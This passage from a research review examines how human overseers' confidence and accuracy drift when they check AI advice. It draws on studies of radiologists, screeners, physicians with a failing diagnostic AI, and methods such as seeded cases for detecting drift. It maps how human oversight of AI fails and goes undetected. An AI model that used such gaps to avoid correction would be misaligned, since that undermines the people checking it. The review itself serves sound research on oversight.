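The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from normal tissue hardly changed, but they became more reluctant to flag a possible cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour the same explanation for the English results, in which readers' recall rate started the working day at about 5% and then fell, and a short break only partly reversed the fall. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal images may make readers more reluctant by lowering their expectation of finding a cancer in the next one.

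Whether accuracy fell depends on how it is measured. Fewer than five in every 1,000 Norwegian readings involved a known cancer, so the share of all readings that were correct rose from 94.8% to 96.2% even though sensitivity fell by almost four points. A radiologist whose confidence rose by the same amount as overall accuracy would be well calibrated over the whole batch but would still miss more cancers at the end of it. A reader who has become harder to convince might also dismiss more of an AI's alerts, both correct and incorrect, but neither study tested that.

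Smaller experiments are consistent with these findings. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which 8 to 22 people read sets of images containing unusually many lesions. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary, sensitivity fell and specificity rose over sets of 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, but not over shorter sets of mammograms.

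### Work outside the clinic

The belief that attention fades quickly goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. But a radar signal soon disappears, unlike a mammogram, which the reader can view for as long as they want. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this decline in real work, with mixed results. In one, airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Performance showed little sign of decline at a low or moderate workload, but got worse over time when bags arrived quickly.

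That result is the closest measured parallel here to a security analyst facing a flood of alerts. There are far fewer direct measurements of security analysts and content moderators than of radiologists, partly because analysts' and moderators' work is hard to score. A missed cancer is usually found within a few years, but a security team may never learn that an alert it dismissed was a real attack. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, but they selected these nine because of that fall.

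The reviewer example's drop from 85% to 75% is therefore steep. A drop that large is possible, but the screening studies give no reason to expect it of every experienced professional.

### Decision fatigue and the order of cases

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. In an office job, this might mean approving a request because approval is the usual answer. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. In that study, financial analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

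The best-known example is a 2011 study of parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. Judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break. The researchers assumed the order of the cases was more or less random, and concluded that tired judges fell back on the safe answer of denying parole.

The conclusion depends on that assumption about the order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last before a break. For example, suppose that judges never tire, and that they release 40% of prisoners who have a lawyer and 10% of those who don't. If 90% of the prisoners early in a session have lawyers but only 30% of those late in the session do, the release rate would fall from 37% to 19% even though the judges applied the same standard to every prisoner.

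The dispute is unresolved. According to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), critics mainly argued that the original study exaggerated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had conflicting results.

Case order similarly made radiologists' skill appear to fall in the Norwegian screening data. They correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch, but only 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists sometimes opened a worrying case first because a coworker had mentioned it, which left fewer cancers for the rest of the batch. The researchers therefore excluded the first three positions from their adjusted estimates.

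Andersson and colleagues avoided the problem in a study of nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. Calls go to whichever nurse is free, so nurses cannot choose or reorder them. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap for a few hours each afternoon, when both groups answer calls from the same pool of patients. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken four.

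The researchers fixed their predictions and methods before they received the main data. They predicted that, if decision fatigue was real, the morning nurses would more often choose their usual rating for that type of complaint, and would give higher ratings overall, since sending a patient to a doctor is the safe choice. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher among the morning nurses, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second test compared busy runs of calls before and after breaks, and the small differences there were in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four comparisons, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

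A study could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. People who ring at midnight may well be sicker, and ordinary clinics are closed then, but the rise looks just like decision fatigue.

The test is strong evidence against a large, general shift towards the default. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the researchers did not know which ratings were correct. A nurse could choose the usual rating as often as before but for the wrong patients. The nurses took only about 21 calls in a typical shift and had software to guide their questions, so the result may not apply to a moderator who rules on hundreds of posts.

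### The pull of the previous case

Serial dependence can mislead even an expert who is wide awake. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested 13 radiologists with simulated lesions, which were blurred grey shapes set against real breast tissue. Each shape appeared for half a second, and the radiologist then adjusted a second shape to match it. The 147 shapes blended gradually into one another, so the researchers could measure the size and direction of every error.

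The radiologists' answers were biased towards the previous shape by about 13% of the difference between the two shapes. When the researchers sorted the shapes into three categories, mistaken answers fell in the previous shape's category eight percentage points more often than expected by chance. The shape two back had a weaker effect, and the shape three back had no detectable effect. Students with no medical training showed about the same bias (14%), so expertise seems to offer little protection.

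*Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* explains why such a habit might exist. Objects rarely change from one moment to the next, so combining what we see now with what we just saw normally makes vision steadier. This assumption of stability fails when consecutive patients are unrelated, and so does the similar assumption that may cause confidence leak.

It is unclear how much this matters in a clinic. The pull lasted for about five to ten seconds, whereas the English screening readers spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman. It was strongest when the two shapes were similar and appeared close together, but in screening the previous case usually contains no lesion. Manassi and colleagues add that looking at an image for longer can instead push the next judgement away from it. The danger is probably greater in fast work on similar items, such as moderating a stream of near-identical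 posts. Even there, the pull would add errors throughout the day, so it would not by itself make the last hour worse than the first.

### What the studies did not record

Most of these studies did not ask people how sure they were of each decision, so they cannot show whether confidence followed accuracy. Some recorded how likely readers thought cancer was, but not how likely they thought they were to be right. Norwegian radiologists score every breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious), and the conference readers used a similar scale for each lesion they marked. A radiologist who is certain that a breast is healthy and one who has a slight doubt may both give it a 1. The scores therefore don't show how confident the Norwegian radiologists were in their correct all-clears, which made up about 95% of their readings.

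One small study, *Diagnostic Reasoning for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction (STEMI) Interpretation Is Preserved Despite Fatigue* (Kellogg, Coute and Garra, 2015), did record confidence. Twenty-three trainee emergency doctors read ten difficult heart tracings (ECGs), once during the day and once after a night shift. For each tracing, they decided whether to call in the team that reopens blocked arteries, and rated their confidence in the decision on an 11-point scale. They were far sleepier after the night shift, but their median accuracy was 70% both times and their confidence did not change significantly.

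Results for individual tracings were less reassuring. On one, accuracy fell from 70% by day to 35% after the night shift, while median confidence fell only from 7 to 6. On another, accuracy fell from 75% to 40% and confidence rose from 8 to 9, though neither of those changes was statistically significant. With ten tracings to compare, a difference in accuracy as large as the one on the first tracing would occur by chance about one time in four. But the night test always came at least a month after the day test, so further training or memory of the tracings could have hidden a real decline.

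## How does AI advice itself move the overseer's confidence?

People who see how confident an AI is tend to shift their own confidence towards the AI's, even when they answer a case before seeing its advice. In the main experiment on this effect, the shift was probably about two percentage points, and most of it remained after people stopped working with the AI. This is much smaller than the ten-point fall that eliminated all of the late-shift reviewer's useful overrides. But an assistant can keep influencing the overseer's confidence all day, whereas the carry-over from any single case soon fades. A system meant to correct confidence drift may therefore be causing some of it.

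AI advice can also change how much people trust the AI, or how often they are right, without changing their self-confidence. A reviewer might trust a failing AI less but feel as sure of themselves as before, or make more mistakes without noticing.

### Confidence moves towards the AI's

When people make decisions together and can see how sure the others are, their average confidence becomes more alike, even if their accuracy differs. Li and colleagues tested whether this also happens with an AI. They showed 270 people in the United States eight facts about each of 120 strangers, such as age, occupation and years of education, and asked whether the stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered by moving a slider left or right from the middle, moving it further to report more confidence, from 51% to 100%.

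Participants judged 40 strangers alone, then 40 with the AI, then another 40 alone. During the AI stage, they gave their own answer and confidence for each stranger before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%) and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Without its help, participants were right 64% of the time.

For each stage, the researchers measured the gap between a person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations smaller when people worked with the AI than before. When they worked alone again, it widened slightly but stayed 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. In one group, the gaps during the AI stage had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the gaps varied about as much in the other groups and stages, the two reductions are roughly 2.2 and 1.5 points. Accuracy did not change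 significantly between stages, so this looks like confidence drift in the strict sense.

Participants rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's rating for each stranger, so the influence must have come from its ratings for earlier strangers. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's advice on a case prevents that advice from affecting their answer, but their confidence may still reflect what the AI displayed earlier in the shift.

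The AI's role made no detectable difference to how people's confidence shifted. A third of participants made the final decision with the AI as an adviser. For another third, the system used the answer of whichever was more confident, the participant or the AI. The rest gave an answer that didn't count, then watched the AI decide. Even in this last group, people's confidence moved towards the AI's, so an AI's confidence may influence a reviewer's even when the reviewer doesn't act on its advice.

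Feedback made more difference. Half of the participants learnt after every case whether they had been right. In the group without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations during the AI stage and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. In the group with feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and the remaining difference afterwards was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists and security analysts seldom learn the right answer immediately, so they are more like the group without feedback.

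The experiment had no group that judged all 120 strangers without an AI, so something other than the AI could explain the change in confidence. During the AI stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that made people generally more confident, including practice, would also have brought them closer to 80.4%. Practice alone does not explain the pattern well, because it should have kept narrowing the gap in the last stage, but the gap widened slightly. However, each stage used different strangers, and the researchers did not match how hard the cases were, so part of the pattern could be due to the middle set feeling easier.

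### How a well-calibrated AI can miscalibrate people

The AI's confidence accurately reflected how often its answers were right. Participants adopted a similar level of confidence in their own answers, which were right much less often.

Whether moving towards the AI's confidence harms a person's calibration depends on where they start. Li and colleagues found that 201 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it took their confidence further from their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident and gained from moving up towards the AI until their confidence passed their accuracy. Most participants were in the first group because the AI was much better at the task than they were. A weaker AI that reported lower confidence would have pulled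 more of them in the right direction.

In the reviewer example, the AI reports 80% confidence throughout the shift. A reviewer who aligned with it completely would also report 80% throughout, which is five points too low early on and five points too high at the end. They would look perfectly calibrated on average over the shift, but no one could tell from their confidence that the AI had become the more accurate of the two. Alignment seems to be much weaker in practice, but it would still erase some of this information.

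The data contain hints of this loss. Before the AI stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI disrupted the link, but the link was already weak and they did not report a test of the change. They also looked at people's averages, so it is unclear whether participants still felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

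Calibration was also related to the quality of decisions. Among people who received AI advice, those with larger calibration errors more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34). They less often gave up a right answer for bad advice (−0.23), but fewer of their final decisions were right (−0.22). The correlation with final accuracy was stronger (−0.43) when the system simply took the answer of the more confident party. The system then more often chose the person when the AI was right, and the AI when the person was right. Lack of skill may again explain part of these correlations.

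### Agreement as false feedback

Li and colleagues think that people imitate the AI's confidence, often without meaning to, as they do with other people. Another possible explanation is that a reviewer who never learns the right answer treats the AI's agreement as a sign of being right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because even participants who only watched the AI decide had already given their own answer and could see whether the AI agreed.

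Agreement is good evidence if the two parties make independent errors. Late in the shift, the reviewer and the AI are both right on 60 cases in every hundred and both wrong on 5. When they agree, then, they are right 92% of the time, and the reviewer should feel surer than the usual 75%. But the same features of a case, such as a blurred scan or a cleverly worded scam, can mislead both of them. If the reviewer is wrong on a share *a* of yes/no cases, the AI is wrong on a share *b*, and both are wrong on a share *s*, then

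P(right | they agree) = (1 − a − b + s) / (1 − a − b + 2s)

For the late-shift reviewer, *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.20.

| AI errors that the reviewer also makes | Agreements per 100 cases | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 (independent errors) | 65 | 92% |
| 10 of 20 | 75 | 87% |
| 15 of 20 | 85 | 82% |
| 20 of 20 | 95 | 79% |

The more errors the reviewer and the AI share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is right. In the bottom row, the AI agrees with 95 of the reviewer's answers, but only 79% of those are right, barely more than the reviewer's 75% over all cases. A reviewer who still assumed that 92% of agreed answers were right would be overconfident by 13 points on almost every case. Those cases include all 20 of the AI's errors, where a second look would be most useful.

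Agreement can also mislead reviewers about their general ability. A reviewer might estimate their accuracy by counting how often the AI agrees with them. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they will underestimate themselves, because the AI agrees with them on 65 cases and they are right on 75. If they share half of the AI's errors, the two numbers are equal. If they share more than half, they will overestimate themselves.

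The income experiment seems to have been beyond that point. In the group the AI advised, people's first answers agreed with it on about 69% of cases. Participants were right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, so they would have agreed on only 58% of cases if their errors had been independent. The extra agreement implies that both were wrong on about 13% of cases, so participants shared roughly six in ten of the AI's errors. These figures are approximate because the 64% is an average over every group. Anyone who used their rate of agreement with the AI to estimate their own accuracy would have overestimated it by about five points. Most participants' confidence did rise, but that doesn't prove they were counting agreements.

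People's confidence in their final answers moved much closer to the AI's confidence. In the advised group, the average gap was 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for answers given after seeing the advice. The gap was 3.3 points when the final answer matched the AI's and 6.8 when it did not. By the same rough calculation, first answers that the AI agreed with were right about 82% of the time, so feeling about 80% sure of them was reasonable. Confidence drifts when people carry some of that confidence over to answers the AI has not yet confirmed.

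Genuine feedback can lower self-confidence as well as raise it. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chong and colleagues in which an AI became less accurate. The person and the AI then made more mistakes together, and learning of these mistakes made people less confident in themselves, apparently because they blamed themselves for some of the AI's failures.

### When alignment improves calibration

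Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, included a group with no AI, which Li and colleagues had not done. They gave 159 people the same kind of income task. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged another 20, either alone, with an AI that always gave its advice after their first answer, or with an AI that adapted its help to how well calibrated they had been in practice. Both kinds of help raised accuracy, but only the AI that always advised after the first answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than working alone did.

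Cau and Spano attribute this improvement to people agreeing too readily with the AI and copying its confidence, not to careful assessment of its advice. Differences in what people copied may explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues. Someone who adopts both the answers and the confidence of a well-calibrated AI will also be well calibrated, but someone who keeps their own answers and adopts only the AI's confidence will not. A workplace that checked calibration on final decisions alone could therefore record an improvement when its reviewers had merely stopped disagreeing with the AI.

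Cau and Spano also looked at two personality traits. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy demanding mental work, rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, which includes weighing evidence against a belief they favour, were more accurate with the AI. They agreed with it more often and rejected less of its correct advice, yet felt more in control of their decisions. Neither trait was related to calibration in a separate group of 128 people who worked without an AI. About 91% of that group were overconfident and fewer than 1% underconfident. If most reviewers start out overconfident, an AI that is surer than they are will usually make their calibration worse.

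An AI can affect an overseer's confidence without displaying any of its own, because it takes over part of the work. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (also titled *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*), Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help. Confidence matched accuracy best when people had no help. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who also handed over the work of remembering became underconfident. An assistant that only proposes a diagnosis and one that also keeps track of the patient's details might therefore push a doctor's confidence in opposite directions. The finding needs repeating before anyone designs around it, because it comes from a single short conference paper and copying the AI's confidence would not obviously produce such a reversal.

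### When the AI's own confidence is wrong

The AI in the income experiment had well-calibrated confidence. Many AIs do not, and this directly affects which advice people accept. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on only about a quarter.

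A label counted as calibrated if it gave high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one, and as miscalibrated if it gave low confidence for a right answer or high confidence for a wrong one. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels, an increase that could be due to chance.

The labels had strong effects in both directions. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer about one time in eight if the AI's confidence was low and about one time in three if it was high. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its help about one time in seven if its confidence was low and about two times in three if it was high.

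Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were miscalibrated, partly because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, which worked when the labels were accurate. Wrong answers were miscalibrated exactly when they were labelled high-confidence, so the experiment cannot separate a reaction to miscalibration from a reaction to the label. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles.

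These results concern accuracy and reliance. Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice, but those ratings were published only as part of a broader score for appropriate reliance. Confidence that rises after agreement on a right answer, or falls after agreement on a wrong one, raises the score, which was 0.47 with calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones. None of these studies tested whether an overconfident AI also makes people surer of answers they give without it. It would if the pull that Li and colleagues measured works for any displayed number.

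### Trust that lags behind the AI's performance

Overseers compare their confidence in themselves with their trust in the AI, so a change in either can affect when they override it. Biswas and colleagues measured trust as a belief about the AI's accuracy. In their experiment on handing questions over to an AI, the AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind, in varying order, and saw the right answer after each one. They then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

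People carried their belief in the AI from one task to the next, even though the tasks had little in common. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher. Once the researchers accounted for that earlier belief, the AI's actual record on the first task did not help predict where people started on the second. Similarly, a moderator who has found an assistant good at translating posts might rely on it too much for recognising threats.

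Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The benchmark comes from Bayes' theorem. After the *t*-th answer, the ideal change in belief is

(f − m) / (n + t)

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m* is the ideal belief just before that answer. The number *n* expresses how firmly the person held their starting belief, as if they had already seen that many cases. Biswas and colleagues estimated it by asking people how they would react to one right or one wrong answer.

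Suppose a reviewer starts out believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had watched it handle ten cases. If it then gets ten in a row wrong, their belief should fall to 40%. At the observed rate of 0.52, it would fall only to 59%. Mistakes in estimating *n* could make people seem to update more slowly than they do, but the rate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under several methods of estimating it. The people studied also had perfect feedback. Without it, a reviewer would first have to recognise that the AI was wrong.

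### When the AI stops working

In November 2026, npj Digital Medicine published a randomised experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. According to Neely's commentary on the study, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

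The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so the physicians overrode it whenever they answered correctly and were not following it blindly. It is hard to say how many of their errors the AI caused, because Neely does not say how accurate they would have been without it. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which may have made the cases harder for anyone.

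Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said so. The other 30 did not report that it had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. This finding concerns trust in the AI, or awareness of its performance. Neely gives no ratings of how confident the physicians were in their own answers.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Designers often recommend this safeguard because they expect people who have already thought a case through to be harder to mislead. It did not improve performance; in the final block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the size of that difference is uncertain, but the result does not support relying on this safeguard to catch a failing AI.

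Answering first did not help, possibly because the AI's agreement gave physicians false feedback. An AI that is always wrong agrees with physicians only when they are wrong too, and disagrees with every correct answer. Physicians who treated agreement as confirmation would have become surer of their mistakes and begun to doubt their correct answers. Those who had already committed to an answer could compare it with the AI's on every case. This explanation remains a guess until someone measures confidence in such an experiment.

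Neely notes other limits. The task tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The abrupt failure makes the low detection rate more worrying, because a gradual decline should be harder to notice than a fall to zero.

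## Can a system tell that an overseer's confidence has drifted?

A system usually cannot detect drift in an overseer's confidence within a single shift. It would have to estimate how sure the overseer is and how often they are right, then show that the gap between the two had changed. Overseers can rate their confidence on every case, but their accuracy is much harder to measure because nobody knows the right answer to most cases when the overseer decides them. Records from many shifts or many people can still reveal patterns that are not visible in one person's shift.

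The reviewer in the running example might feel 85% sure all day. Their ratings would then stay the same, and a system could detect the ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy at the end of the shift only by measuring accuracy.

### Asking for a rating

The obvious way to measure an overseer's confidence is to ask. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent and rate their confidence in the finished code after each one. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unfixed, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

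The ratings also failed to reflect a change in accuracy. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17, then 4.09). A question about how thoroughly they had checked the code was more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the one they fixed. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people who gave higher ratings overall did not check more than others.

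Asking overseers how confident they are can also change their decisions. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, briefly showed people two squares and asked which contained more dots. People were right 78% of the time when they chose between "left" and "right", but 75% of the time when they chose between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". In a second experiment, the figures were 79% and 71%, and people who answered first and then rated their confidence were right 80% of the time. Separating the two steps therefore seems to avoid the problem.

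Even confidence ratings given after a decision may affect later decisions. Bonder and Gopher (2019), in *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task*, flashed a square at 44 students for less than a tenth of a second and asked which side had a gap. One group rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each of 200 practice trials. A second group waited 1.5 seconds instead, about as long as a rating took, and a third did the task without ratings or added waits. All three groups then did 400 more trials without ratings.

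In those later trials, the students who had practised rating their confidence were more accurate than those who had only done the task (p = 0.036). They also took longer over their wrong answers than either of the other groups, which suggests that they had learnt to slow down when a trial was difficult. They were more accurate than the students who had waited, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.053), so the pause may explain part of the improvement. Each group had only 14 or 15 people, and the third group's results came from an earlier study. Still, the experiment suggests that measuring people's confidence changes how they work. If introducing ratings makes reviewers more careful, a workplace can't use those ratings to learn how the reviewers performed without them.

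Rating their confidence may affect people differently depending on how well they expect to do. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave people reasoning puzzles. In one experiment, people who expected to do well solved more puzzles if they rated their confidence after each one. In another, people who expected to do badly solved fewer if they did so. The word "confident" may be responsible, because there was a similar effect when people were asked how confident they were that two squares had the same colour. Asking how "likely" an answer was to be right had no detectable effect on performance, but these ratings were less closely correlated with correctness than the confidence ratings were (0.44, compared with 0.68).

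Asking for ratings also takes time. At 1.5 seconds each, a moderator would spend 25 minutes rating their confidence on 1,000 posts. A workplace could instead ask about a random sample of cases, or try to predict confidence without asking, although Takayanagi and colleagues could tell high from low self-confidence with only 67% accuracy.

### Signals that need no questions

Response time is easy to record. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the difference overstates how well a short time would work as a warning. People can also get faster through practice. The volunteers who sorted letters from numbers became faster and more accurate, and the English mammogram readers sped up without finding significantly fewer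 cancers.

Records of typing and clicking have a similar weakness. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on those where they did not, so careful reading can look like inactivity. People can also be active without checking effectively. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 35 did their checks produce evidence that could expose the defect. More specific patterns might work better. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that one pattern among people who relied too much on a chatbot was switching back and forth between the chatbot and the task, scrolling once and then clicking each time. But this pattern measures copying, which someone might do whether or not they felt sure.

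The rate of agreement with the AI is just as easy to record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes shifts in this rate as a sign that people are overseeing an AI agent less effectively. A rise might come from approval fatigue, in which people approve requests by habit, but people would also approve more requests if the AI improved. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) notes that agreement is also hard to interpret unless the person gave their own answer first.

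First answers do not remove the ambiguity. In the reviewer example, the reviewer's first answers match the AI's in 71% of cases early in the shift and 65% late. The agreement rate would fall by the same amount if the reviewer's accuracy stayed at 85% and the AI's fell from 80% to 71%.

Physiological measures have not done better so far. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart activity and breathing with a watch. Overall, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they did not (167). But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one, so an alarm based on the overall figures would have been wrong for many of them. The watch data did not separate fixed from missed defects, and showed only that physical arousal declined over the session.

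Electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp, may offer a measure of confidence. Kopčanová and colleagues found that on trials where people felt confident, alpha waves were weaker just after a character appeared, even after accounting for how far into the session each trial came. But they found no link between brain rhythms and whether the answer was right. EEG might therefore help to estimate how sure someone is, but there was no sign in this study that it could show whether they are right. Alpha waves also seemed to predict response times until the researchers accounted for time elapsed. Both had changed steadily over the session, and time elapsed alone would have predicted response times just as well. EEG would also require a reviewer to wear 32 electrodes, when they could rate their confidence by pressing a key, and laws on monitoring workers may limit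 what an employer can collect.

### Seeded cases

A workplace can measure accuracy directly within a single shift by slipping cases with known answers, called seeded cases, into the queue. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

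In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these seeded images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They asked how many images it takes before differences between screeners' scores reflect real differences in skill. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. The average screener saw 345 images in six months, or roughly three per working day.

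The scores reflected performance on real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on seeded images.

Seeded cases must be realistic, however, because someone who recognises the tests can score well on them while paying less attention to everything else. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) asked 51 screeners to judge 600 seeded images, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The images can also become too easy. As the average detection rate climbed to around 90% in the four-year study, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93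 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often.

The airport's data also lacked a usable count of false alarms. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) concludes that long spells of screening change how readily people raise an alarm more than how well they detect threats. The false alarm count matters because a screener who becomes more suspicious will find more of the seeded threats and also stop more harmless bags. To measure someone who checks an AI, a workplace would need seeded cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because otherwise the reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

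Seeded cases can also change a reviewer's behaviour. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and airports add test threats partly to counteract this. In the coding experiment, some tasks had an obvious defect that failed the automatic checks. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may be due to chance. If finding an error briefly sharpens attention, though, two seeded cases close together would make a reviewer look more vigilant than usual.

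### How many cases it takes

The number of seeded cases needed in each half of a shift, to tell an accuracy of p₁ from one of p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference. For the reviewer whose accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 cases in each half of the shift.

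Few workplaces could provide 500 seeded cases in one shift. A moderator who rules on 1,000 posts, 4% of them seeded, would see 20 seeded posts in each half of the shift, which would give about a 12% chance of detecting the ten-point fall. A screener who sees three seeded cases a day would need more than 160 shifts to reach 500.

The same method gives the numbers needed for other signals.

| Change to detect | Cases needed at each end | Known answers needed? |
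|---|---|---|
| Average confidence falls by 10 points | About 60 | No |
| First answers matching the AI's fall from 71% to 65% | About 940 | No |
| Accuracy falls from 85% to 75% | About 250 | Yes |
| Radiologists' sensitivity falls from 88.6% to 84.8% | About 1,250 cancers | Yes |

The first row assumes that a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the ratings were independent, 35 cases would be enough, but confidence leak makes neighbouring ratings similar, so each one adds less information. A system could therefore detect a ten-point change in confidence well within a shift, without being able to tell whether accuracy had changed to match. It would also need many cases with known answers to find out whether the reviewer is still more confident when right than when wrong. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that measures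 of this ability become reliable with about 100 trials.

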